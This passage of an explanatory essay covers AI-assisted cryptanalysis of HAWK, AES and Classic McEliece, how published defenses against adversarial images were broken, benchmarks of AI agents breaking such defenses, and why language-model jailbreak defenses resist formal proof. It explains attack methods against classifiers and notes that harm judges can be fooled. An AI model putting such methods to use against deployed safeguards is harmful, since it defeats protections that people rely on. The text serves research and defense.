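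The team withdrew HAWK from NIST's process the same day, explaining in its statement that the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive with other lattice schemes. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, maintains that HAWK was not completely broken. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), he says people could still use it securely, but not efficiently enough to justify choosing it. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, a status page updated in October 2026, marks HAWK as withdrawn and lists eight remaining candidates. One of them, SQIsign, uses maps between elliptic curves, as SIKE did.

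Others could measure how far HAWK's guarantee had failed because its designers had named the problem it relied on and estimated how much computation solving it would take for each key size. Anyone could see the drop from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and work out what a repair would require. A forum operator whose spam filter misses a new spelling has no comparable estimate of how much harder the next evasion will be.

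### Seven rounds of AES

The AES attack is much further from practical use. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, by Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, describes a faster version of a 2013 attack. It applies to AES-128 with seven rounds instead of the full ten.

The 2013 attack works from both ends of the cipher towards the middle. The attacker encrypts 256 messages chosen to differ in one byte when they enter the middle of the cipher, then follows one byte through the next four rounds to get a list of 256 byte values. There are 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible lists of this length, but four rounds of AES can produce at most 2²⁰⁰ of them, because 25 bytes of internal data determine the whole list. Later researchers reduced this number enough to make an attack on AES-128 faster, in theory, than trying every key. The attacker first prepares a table of the lists that can occur.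 She then guesses the key bytes needed to undo the outer rounds, computes the list from real ciphertexts, and rejects the guess if the list is not in the table.

Previously, an attacker had to guess nine key bytes. The new attack removes one of them, which leaves 256 times fewer guesses to test because a byte has 256 possible values. After a suitable rearrangement, the unknown byte affects every entry in the list in the same way, multiplying it by one constant and adding another. The new attack therefore replaces the list with a fingerprint that this change does not affect. For example, tripling 1, 2 and 4 and adding 5 gives 8, 11 and 17, and the second gap is still twice the first. Nasr and Carlini call their version a Möbius bridge. It works because the AES substitution table has a simple algebraic form, which the designers chose for its provable resistance to differential attacks.

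Computing the fingerprints uses up some of the saving, but further optimizations recover it. The estimated work falls from 2⁹⁹ encryptions to between 2⁸⁹·³ and 2⁹¹·⁴, depending on how one counts, making the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

The attack does not affect the full ten-round cipher because it covers only seven rounds. Even against seven rounds, the attacker must persuade someone to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ specially chosen blocks under one key. Sending that many blocks at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years, according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a technical walkthrough. The counter-mode guarantee no longer holds after 2⁶⁴ blocks, so a user would have to change keys long before reaching 2¹⁰⁵.

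Nobody can run the full attack, so the researchers tested it in pieces. They ran all of it on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. On full-size seven-round AES they recovered all 50 planted keys, but they supplied the matching table entry and the rare pair of messages that a real attacker would have to find. They also checked part of the argument with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in an idea that the model had produced in a week. The cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering, still questions how much of the speedup would remain in a real implementation.

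Anthropic reports a larger improvement against LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and finishes within an hour on a desktop computer. The company had not yet published the details, but an attack that can be run is easy to check by picking a random key and seeing whether the program finds it. Anthropic and academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin have also built CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for testing how well language models can attack them. It should show whether such results become routine as models improve.

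### A way to recognize Classic McEliece keys

Classic McEliece comes from a much older line of work than HAWK. Robert McEliece proposed the original scheme in 1978, using error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair damaged bits. Bob chooses a Goppa code, whose structure makes errors easy to correct, and publishes a scrambled description that hides this structure. Alice encodes her message with the public description and deliberately flips some of the bits. Bob uses the hidden structure to remove the errors. The code looks random to an attacker, and nobody knows a fast way to correct many errors in a random code.

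An attacker can try generic decoding, which means correcting the errors without using the code's hidden structure, or she can look for that structure in the public key. A distinguisher is an algorithm that tells a real public key from a random table of the same size. This is a small step toward finding the structure, but it does not decrypt any message or recover the private key.

Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues (2026), in *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem*, found a test that distinguishes a public key built from a Goppa code from a random table. It sets aside one column, finds polynomials that vanish in a particular way at all the other columns, and checks whether they also vanish at the missing one. They always do for a Goppa code but often don't for a random table, so repeating the test with other columns makes the answer nearly certain.

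The running time is quasipolynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial in the code's length n but far more slowly than an exponential. For example, when n doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, n raised to the power log₂ n grows from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹, while 2ⁿ grows from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸. A designer who lengthens the code therefore gains much less security than usual.

Whether a distinguisher breaks a scheme depends on what the scheme's guarantee assumes. The proof for Elgamal encryption assumes that nobody can tell the shared number from a random one, so a distinguisher for those numbers would make that assumption false. Classic McEliece's designers assume only that nobody can recover a random message from its ciphertext. When another distinguisher appeared in 2024, Daniel J. Bernstein replied for the team that even a fast one would not violate its security claims. He added that the distinguisher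 required more computation than generic decoding. Ivezic (2026), in *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding*, observes that Bernstein's point about the claims still holds for the new attack, but his point about computation does not. The estimates are 2¹¹⁴ to 2¹²⁴ operations for the attack and 2¹⁵¹ to 2²⁸⁷ for generic decoding.

Ghoshal and colleagues also extended their method to decrypt messages, but this part relies on unproven assumptions. Ivezic reports that they ran 1,800 partial tests of the step that identifies flipped bits, and it found every flipped bit in 1,769 of them. They could not test the whole attack on a Goppa code of the required kind, because even the smallest case was too large. In the conference slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (16 August 2026), Markku-Juhani Saarinen of Tampere University called the decryption attack a conjecture. He had found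 neither convincing evidence that it works against Classic McEliece nor a clear refutation.

Later that month he estimated the cost of a related attack that would recover the private key itself. Saarinen (2026), in *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece*, last revised in September, gives figures for all five versions of the scheme. The smallest and one of the largest compare as follows, though the cost models differ somewhat:

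| Attack | mceliece348864 | mceliece8192128 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic decoding | 2¹⁵¹ | 2²⁸⁷ |
| Distinguisher | 2¹¹⁴ | 2¹²⁴ |
| Key recovery, if it works | 2¹²⁷ | 2¹³⁷ |

All five of Saarinen's estimates are below the difficulty NIST sets for the security category each version claims. The larger version gains only about 10 bits of security against key recovery, compared with 136 against generic decoding. If the attack works, longer keys will no longer provide the protection that users chose them for.

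The estimates hold only if the attack's tests identify enough of the hidden values without ambiguity. They also count only arithmetic, leaving out the work of finding where data is stored and moving it. That is a serious omission for an attack that needs roughly 350 terabytes to 77 petabytes of working memory. Some stages have only budgeted figures. Even if the estimates are correct, 2¹²⁷ operations is far beyond the capacity of any computer.

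### Does AI threaten public-key encryption?

The day after HAWK's withdrawal, Cong Ling of Imperial College London wrote on NIST's discussion forum that AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis and, in the worst case, would break every cryptosystem that people have designed. In June, Ling and his co-authors had published *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026), which claimed an attack that would run in polynomial time if four unproven assumptions about numbers were true.

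Saarinen tested that claim using AI models from two companies. According to his slides, a critical step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts at a small size and in none of 51 at twice that size. He concluded that the number of attempts needed grows too fast for the attack to run in polynomial time. Ling acknowledged in his forum post that one of the assumptions was false. Anthropic announced a working attack on HAWK three weeks after this refutation.

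Green thinks the danger is greater for public-key schemes than for ciphers such as AES. A cipher's designer can keep adding messy operations until no useful pattern remains. A public-key scheme needs a calculation that is hard to undo except for someone who holds the secret. Only a few mathematical structures are known to allow this, and Green doubts that enough people have studied them to rule out good undiscovered attacks. If all these structures failed, people could still encrypt with AES, but two strangers would have no comparable way to agree on a key over an open network.

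The attacks of 2026 fit this distinction. The attack on HAWK used a symmetry in its structure, and Classic McEliece's hidden structure exposed its keys. The AES result exploits the most regular part of the cipher, but it goes no further because the rest mixes the bytes thoroughly. The record is too short to predict which schemes will fail next. A scheme's age is not a reliable guide, since HAWK dates from 2022 and the McEliece design had survived for nearly five decades.

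It is also unclear how much of this progress came from AI. The HAWK attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing fees. The person directing the model was not a lattice expert, and Straznickas and Weis credit AI assistance for most of the mathematical discoveries. But van Gent told Leiden University that only one modest step had been missing from his work with Pulles. A human researcher also reached similar results later the same week. Ducas argues that the final step is often easier than finding the right direction.

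For AES, Anthropic describes the discovery as almost entirely autonomous. The model's early output included the claim that nothing easy was left to find in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher then told it to keep looking for something worth publishing and rejected its proposal to switch to another target. For Classic McEliece, Ivezic notes that the authors attribute the main results to human trial and error without AI. They used AI tools to check the results, improve the estimates of the resources the attack requires and draft some of the proofs.

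These accounts support a narrower claim than Ling's, that AI models can now search known techniques more thoroughly than the experts had, at a price many organizations can pay. Green notes that the HAWK attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics, which makes it more worrying, because other schemes may have similar gaps that nobody has had time to look for. He also finds that models are better at producing plausible results than correct ones, so someone still has to check each result, which limits how fast attacks can arrive.

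Anthropic presents the HAWK break as the review process working as intended, and there is a good case for that view. NIST publishes candidates so that people will attack them, and when it advanced HAWK in May, it asked for more analysis of the exact problem that Straznickas and Weis later exploited. No users were harmed because nobody had deployed the scheme. But expert reviewers had missed the attack in two rounds, and NIST had suggested in its report that known techniques did not apply to the kind of numbers HAWK used. HAWK might have become a standard before anyone found the attack if NIST had moved faster or the attackers had taken longer.

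### Replacing an algorithm already in use

Classic McEliece is harder to withdraw because it is already standardized and in use. NIST passed it over in 2025, mainly because of its large public keys, and chose another code-based scheme, HQC. But the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) added it to a standard in June 2026, two months before the new attack. The German government's information-security office recommends it, and the privacy service Mullvad has used it by default in its desktop software since January 2025.

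Mullvad combines Classic McEliece with ML-KEM, a lattice scheme that NIST has standardized. In this hybrid, each scheme produces a secret and the software derives the final key from both, so an attacker must break both schemes to read the traffic. Ivezic therefore advises users to keep Classic McEliece where it is part of a hybrid and to look for systems that rely on it alone. He also recommends recording which mathematical problem each system depends on, because products from different suppliers may fail together if they depend on the same problem.

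The choice of partner scheme matters most for messages that must stay secret for decades. An eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic today and attack it later, so users have to choose the partner before they send the messages. If Classic McEliece is paired with an elliptic-curve scheme, a future quantum computer will break the elliptic-curve scheme, and an attack on Classic McEliece would then expose all the stored traffic. If it is paired with ML-KEM, the eavesdropper must also break ML-KEM, which quantum computers are not known to be able to do.

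## Defenses for image classifiers and how they were broken

After the attacks on HAWK and Classic McEliece, outsiders could estimate how many operations an attacker would still need. Researchers who defend image classifiers usually report the percentage of images that a network still labels correctly under attack. That percentage depends on the attack as well as the network. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers repeatedly attacked high-scoring published defenses more carefully and lowered their scores, often to zero.

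### Searching for an adversarial image

The search for an adversarial example is a maximization problem. For an image x with correct label y, the attacker tries to solve

maximize L(f(x′), y) subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here f is the network, x′ is the altered image and L is the loss. The attacker wants the most damaging image among those that look almost the same as the original. A 32-by-32-pixel color image has 3,072 brightness values. If each can rise or fall by up to 8 levels, there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ candidates, far too many to try.

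Gradient ascent is a shortcut. The attacker moves every pixel a small step in whichever direction the gradient shows will raise the loss, recomputes the gradient for the new image, and repeats. If a pixel goes past the limit, she moves it back. A pixel that starts at brightness 100 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108, but with ε = 8 it can go no higher. In symbols, each step is

x′ ← Proj(x′ + α × sign(∇L))

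where ∇L is the gradient, α is the step size, "sign" keeps only the direction for each pixel, and Proj enforces the limit. Researchers call this method projected gradient descent, or PGD, even though here it climbs.

PGD can fail to find an adversarial image even when one exists. It may stop at a local maximum of the loss, or the gradient may not give a useful search direction. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on a network's true robustness, and a better attack can lower that bound.

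Most of the experiments described here use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks. An ordinary network labels about 95 percent of them correctly. The usual ε is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 levels out of 256.

### Defensive distillation

In 2016 Papernot and colleagues published a defense called defensive distillation. Goodfellow and Papernot explain in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that it trains two networks in turn. The first is trained on ordinary labels, which mark a picture as 100 percent dog. The second is trained on the first network's outputs, such as 95 percent dog. This makes the second network respond more smoothly to small changes in its input, and it resisted the attacks that the defense's designers tried.

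The weakness of defensive distillation lay in how a network turns scores into probabilities. The network raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. During distillation, the program first divides the scores by a large constant. The finished network skips that division, so the gaps between its scores become very large. Suppose the score for "dog" is 200 higher than the scores for the other nine labels. The probability of "truck" is then about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The loss therefore appears flat, and gradient ascent has no direction in which to change the image.

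Carlini and David Wagner broke the defense the same year. An attacker can divide the scores by a large constant again, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) recall in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The order of the scores stays the same, so the label does too. But dividing by 100 shrinks the gap in the example to 2 and raises the probability of "truck" to about 6 percent, which is enough to give a usable gradient.

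Goodfellow and Papernot call this kind of failure gradient masking. They imagine modifying a network to report only its top label, without probabilities. A tiny change to the image no longer changes the output, so an attacker cannot tell how to alter the image to fool the network. But every image that fooled the network before still does, and the attacker can find such images by attacking a substitute network.

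### The 2018 study of hidden gradients

Other defenses hid their gradients in less obvious ways. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine that a leading machine-learning conference, ICLR, had accepted that year. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker who knew the network and the defense, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unstable. The researchers broke six of them completely and one partially, within the limits on the attacker that each paper had set. Four of the seven show the pattern:

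| Defense | What it does | Reported accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each brightness value into a row of 1s and 0s | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from pieces of clean ones | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | Resizes the image and adds a border at random | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a similar, more typical one | 46% | 9% |

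The rows are not comparable with each other, because the defenses used different images and limits.

Thermometer encoding writes a brightness of 0.66 as 1111110000. A slightly brighter pixel gets the same code, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but computed the gradient as if the encoding rose smoothly instead of in steps. They attacked JPEG compression, one of the input transformations, in a similar way. A compressed photograph looks much like the original, so they computed the gradient as if compression had changed nothing. Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps.

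Randomized defenses required a different attack. If a defense resizes each image at random, a gradient computed for one size may be useless for the next. The researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws and used the average to guide the attack, a technique called expectation over transformation. The resizing defense's designers had dismissed such an attack as computationally impossible because it had to account for so many random choices.

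The seventh defense, Defense-GAN, replaces an image of a handwritten digit with the closest image that a second network can generate. It partly withstood the attack, which succeeded only 45 percent of the time.

Newer systems have these weaknesses too. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) covers AI agents that read images of shopping pages. With JPEG compression as the defense, an agent's accuracy was 40 percent against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3 percent against one who did. The test used only 60 pages, so both figures are rough, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

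### The 2020 study of 13 defenses

The field responded to these failures by testing defenses harder. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no designers had tried adaptive attacks in 2017. About a third did so in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The researchers then picked 13 recent defenses from three leading conferences, choosing them for the variety of their ideas, and found a way around every one. These six show the range of results:

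| Defense | What it does | Reported accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each answer a different yes-or-no question | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ on the wrong labels | 48% | 0% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and fills them in again | 35% | 15% |
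| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses one detector per class and picks the highest score | 55% | 37% |
| Mixup Inference | Blends the image with others before labeling it | about 57% | 43.9% |

Every row uses the usual ε of 8 levels except ensemble diversity, which uses about 2.5 levels. The k-Winners-Take-All figures are for a version that also used adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images.

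k-Winners-Take-All was meant to make the gradient useless to attackers. It keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer. A tiny change in the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps up and down and its slope at any one point is meaningless. Attackers averaged the slope over 20,000 random points near the image, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall slope of the loss.

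Some of the 13 defenses try to detect altered images and reject them. One adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores shift more than they would for an ordinary image. Its designers reported catching 71 percent of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues adjusted the attacked image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. After they made the scores match under noise as well, the detector caught none of their images.

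Carlini's slides for a later talk, *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, sum up the 13 results as an "adversarial accuracy of roughly 0%". That is fair for eight of them, which ended at 5 percent or less. Two others, one of them for speech recognition, cannot be scored this way because the researchers measured how large a change the attack needed, which was about as large as on an undefended system. The summary is wrong for the last three rows of the table. Mixup Inference kept 43.9 percent accuracy, but almost none of that came from the blending, since the underlying network scored 42.5 percent without it. ME-Net is more of an exception. Training on damaged and repaired pictures seems to have made its network slightly more robust, and the researchers could not push that network's accuracy below 10 percent even when they attacked it alone.

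### How the original tests went wrong

Many of the papers proposing these defenses devoted pages to attacks, but the designers chose and ran their tests poorly. The attackers of 2020 broke the defenses with existing techniques.

Some designers tested their defenses with fixed attacks, which do not adapt to the defense. One defense compresses images before classifying them. Its designers made adversarial images for an undefended network, compressed them, and found that they no longer fooled it. But an attacker who knows about the compression would include it in her calculation. When Tramèr and colleagues did this, a standard attack succeeded with no other change.

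Other evaluations stopped their attacks too early. The one for the ensemble diversity defense ran PGD for only 10 steps. Tripling the step size alone cut accuracy from 48 percent to 26 percent. Running 50 steps lowered it to 20 percent, and 250 steps to 10 percent. Three attempts per image lowered it to 7 percent, a different kind of attack to 5 percent, and repeating that attack to zero.

An attack can also be weak because it optimizes the wrong quantity. The defense with one detector per class picks the class with the highest score, and its designers attacked it by raising the highest wrong score. If the true class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3, adding 4 to both raises the wrong score to 7 but leaves the label unchanged, because the true class now scores 9. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised the wrong score relative to the true one, and accuracy fell from 55 percent to 37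 percent.

Such mistakes are easy to make because a robustness test is harder to specify than an ordinary test. Carlini's *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* shows code for both tests, which differs in a single term. An ordinary test runs the network on the test images, while a robustness test runs it on A(images, network), where A is an attack. Everyone can share the same test images, but each tester has to supply a good attack, and a designer who hopes the defense works has little reason to keep improving an attack that fails.

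Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed because of masked gradients:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attacker who cannot see the gradient does better than one who can.
- Random changes succeed where gradient ascent does not.
- A larger ε does not help the attacker.
- Some images survive even with no limit on ε.

The error-correcting defense showed a similar sign. Its designers reported nearly 40 percent accuracy at ε = 0.5. An attacker allowed changes that large can turn every image a uniform mid-gray, and no network can then sort ten equally common classes with better than 10 percent accuracy. The attack must therefore have missed adversarial images, but the designers had taken the same results as evidence that they were not masking gradients.

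Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the five signs of gradient masking as a sufficient test, although some defenses mask gradients without showing them. Tramèr and colleagues argue more broadly that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Attacks that broke earlier defenses may therefore fail against a new one.

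### Adversarial training

Two of the nine defenses in the 2018 study held up as their designers had claimed. Both train a network on adversarial images until it learns to label them correctly. One of them, cascade adversarial training, claimed only 16 percent accuracy at about half the usual ε. The other, by Aleksander Madry and his colleagues, reaches over 70 percent at the same ε. Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training instead solves

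minimize over θ: the average of [ maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where δ is the change to the image. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the trainer's. For each batch of training images, the program runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the resulting images. As the network changes, the attack has to find new weaknesses.

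The strength of the attack used in training makes a large difference. Goodfellow and Papernot describe earlier networks trained on images that an attacker can make in one step. These networks resisted new one-step attacks but usually fell to attacks with many steps. Madry's group trained against many-step attacks from the start. Thermometer encoding's designers reported 80 percent accuracy when they added adversarial training, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30 percent, below what adversarial training achieves alone. The training had been weak because the encoding blocked the attack it used.

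On CIFAR-10, Athalye and colleagues list 47 percent accuracy for Madry's network at the usual ε. They found no sign of masked gradients and could not invalidate its designers' claims. The defense is still heuristic because PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a network can do well against every image PGD found and still fail on one it missed. Certified robustness, which requires a proof that no such image exists, needs other methods.

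Adversarial training also makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. Suppose a faint texture that changes pixels by only 4 brightness levels helps to tell cats from dogs. An attacker who can change each pixel by 8 levels can erase or reverse the texture, so adversarial training teaches the network to ignore it, even though it is a reliable clue in unaltered photographs.

Adversarial training also requires extra computing time. If the inner attack takes ten steps, each update of the weights needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. The protection is narrow, because a network trained against small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few. Eight years after the first study, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as still robust in tests but hard to scale to large models and limited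 to the kind of attack used in training.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2020, compares robust networks, most of them adversarially trained. It ranks them mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks. This prevents designers from choosing weak tests, but a fixed set can still miss a defense's particular weakness. Tramèr and colleagues note that AutoAttack's developers had tried it on four of the same 13 defenses. It only partially succeeded against two that the hand-made attacks broke completely. A place on the leaderboard is therefore good evidence that a defense was not poorly tested, but the reported accuracy is still only an upper limit on its accuracy against the strongest attacks.

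### How much failure each field tolerates

A defense that leaves a network wrong on half of all attacked images counts as a success in this field. Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, compares that standard with the standards of older fields. Carlini's slides credit him with a scale of how often an attack may succeed before experts call a system broken:

| Field | Tolerated attack success | Broken at |
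|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| Systems security | 2⁻³² (about 1 in 4 billion) | 2⁻²⁰ (about 1 in a million) |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹ (1 in 2) | 2⁰ (always) |

Cryptography has a stricter standard than machine learning for what counts as broken. Cryptographers called the 2011 attack on AES a break even though it took only about four times less work than trying every key. In machine learning, a defense can fail on half of all images and still be published, and critics may have to bring its accuracy close to zero before others agree that it is broken. Carlini uses this comparison to question the hopeful idea that machine-learning security is where cryptography was in the 1990s and will soon have its own equivalent of AES.

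The numbers measure different things, however. In cryptography, 2⁻¹²⁸ is the chance that a single random guess hits a 128-bit key, so an attacker who makes 2⁶⁰ guesses has a chance of 2⁻⁶⁸. In machine learning, 2⁻¹ is the share of images on which a complete attack succeeds, and that attack may take hundreds of steps. Cryptographers also accept much larger risks than 2⁻¹²⁸ in practice. For example, the proof for counter mode allows an advantage of 2⁻³³ after 4.5 petabytes of encrypted data, even if AES is perfect.

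An average over images can also understate the danger, because an attacker can often choose which image to alter, whereas a thief cannot choose a bank's key. Evans reports an attack on a CIFAR-10 network that needed about 60,000 queries per image on average but only about 16,000 for the 20 easiest images. A network that withstands attacks on half of all images offers little protection if the attacker needs to get only one image past a filter.

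### Can AI models break these defenses?

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate every defense, because someone has to study each one and adapt the attack to it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models that write and run code can do this work. It includes 51 working implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones from a course for people learning to attack them. An AI agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return the images altered by no more than a set ε. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

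In the first results, general-purpose coding agents broke none of the published defenses. The researchers then built a special agent that split the work into four stages. With this help, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defenses running in the required form and computed gradients for 22. It made a one-step attack work on 13 and a full attack on 11. When a defense masked its gradients, the model never found the right fix, the skill that the 2018 and 2020 studies had depended on. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the programming library TensorFlow.

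The models improved quickly. In a later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of the published defenses on its own, and several agents together broke 37 percent. The agents together broke 87 percent of the course exercises, so much of the remaining difficulty lies in messy research code. A model might have seen known attacks on some of the published defenses in training, but giving a model the relevant attack paper did not help much in the first version.

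These scores are for models from 2025 and earlier, and newer models may score higher. In related work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on. Researchers have published attacks on image classifiers for more than a decade, so an agent attacking these defenses has plenty of earlier work to use.

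## Why neural networks lack comparable proofs

Bellare and colleagues could write a security proof for counter mode because they had an exact definition of the attacker's success, a fully specified encryption method, an assumption about AES that others could study separately, and a secret key. Someone attempting a similar proof for a neural network lacks most of these.

### No formula for a dog or a harmful answer

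A proof needs a precise statement. For encryption, the left-or-right game defines security in a few lines. For an image classifier, the obvious statement is that it labels every picture of a dog "dog". Expressing that mathematically would require a formula that decides from a list of pixel brightnesses whether they show a dog. Nobody knows such a formula, which is why engineers train networks on labelled photographs.

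Researchers therefore use a substitute condition that the label must stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. This condition is precise, but it covers only part of what people want. A network that labels every image "truck" satisfies it. A network can also satisfy it and still misread a stop sign with a few stickers on it, because the stickers change a few pixels by much more than ε.

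Language models lack even a good substitute. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on attacking and defending these models is making no real progress, and they point out that "harmful" has no formal definition. Early researchers searched a model's reply for fixed phrases to decide whether an attack had worked. Most now ask a second language model to judge the reply, so the definition of harm depends on another system that nobody can specify. Many such tests count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the content is harmless. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge. A defense that filters replies with a model much like the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful replies the judge misses. Human judges have trouble too, since few people can tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

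The attacker's options are just as hard to define. A limit on pixel changes makes sense for images because the right answer depends on the picture, and replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack. Instructions for a weapon are dangerous whatever prompt produced them, so there is no reason to restrict the attacker to small changes in an original prompt. But allowing every prompt includes trivial cases, such as a user who asks the model to repeat a harmful paragraph he typed in and learns nothing from the harmful reply. A user may also split a dangerous question into innocent ones and piece together the answer from replies that are each harmless.

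Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard to define or test whether a language model will never produce certain outputs, because the same knowledge can take so many forms. They are answering researchers who think this task should be easier than image classification, since a language model only has to avoid those outputs in every context, while a classifier has to recognize guacamole without ever mistaking a cat for it. A narrower goal is easier to test. If an attacker tries to make an AI assistant send an unauthorized email, a tester can check whether it sent one, but there is still no useful limit on the texts that might cause it to.

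### Weights that nobody chose

Even with an exact specification, a designer must still show that the system meets it. Daemen and Rijmen could do this for particular attacks on AES because they had chosen every step and could calculate how a difference between two messages spreads through the cipher. A network's weights are set by training rather than chosen individually by a designer, and no theory predicts how a trained network will label every possible input.

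A network may also get the right answers by using patterns that people do not notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the correct label well but that a small change can erase or reverse. One example would be a faint texture that helps separate cats from dogs.

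As evidence, the researchers built a training set by altering each image slightly until a network gave it a chosen wrong label, then recording that label as the correct one. To a person, the set looked mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked as cats. But a new network trained on it learned to classify ordinary, correctly labelled images. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about cats that the network could use but people could not see. In a companion experiment, the researchers tried to remove the non-robust features from the images. A network trained in the ordinary way on these modified images was noticeably harder to fool.

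Later researchers disagree about how much this explains. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are useful in the ordinary sense, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes a class of "adversarial bugs", which do not use such features and look more like blind spots in a particular set of weights.

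The explanations can all be partly true, and each makes a proof harder. If the weakness comes from predictive patterns in the data, the network is doing what its training rewarded, so there is no faulty component to repair. If it comes from blind spots, each newly trained network may have different ones. In both cases, the designer cannot list the dangerous inputs in advance.

### What a network verifier checks

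Engineers can still examine a finished network directly with a verifier, a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It searches for a proof that the condition holds for every input in the range, or for a counterexample. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions. Engineers can state what they want from these networks, for example that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

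The difficulty comes from the ReLU, the step that replaces negative results with zero. If we knew which ReLUs output zero, the rest of the network would be a linear formula, whose largest value is easy to find. But each ReLU can be on or off, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 of them, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

Verifiers avoid checking most combinations by working with ranges. Take a tiny network that computes

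y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1, and suppose the condition is that y never exceeds 1.5. Each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, so a simple calculation gives y a maximum of 2, which is not good enough. The verifier then splits the problem. If x is positive, the second ReLU is zero and y is at most 1. If x is negative, the first is zero and y is again at most 1. Two cases are enough to prove the condition. A large network may need so many splits that the verifier runs out of time.

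No known method avoids this in general, because exact checking is NP-complete. In other words, a fast method that worked for every ReLU network would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions such as "a or not b or c". To turn it into a question about a network, write true as 1 and false as 0. The example condition fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and

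ReLU(b − a − c)

equals 1 in that case and 0 in all others. The network computes a similar term for each condition, and its first output is 1 minus their sum. This output reaches 1 only if every condition holds.

There is one loophole. The inputs can be fractions, and setting every variable to 0.5 makes all the terms zero. The network's second output therefore adds up

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

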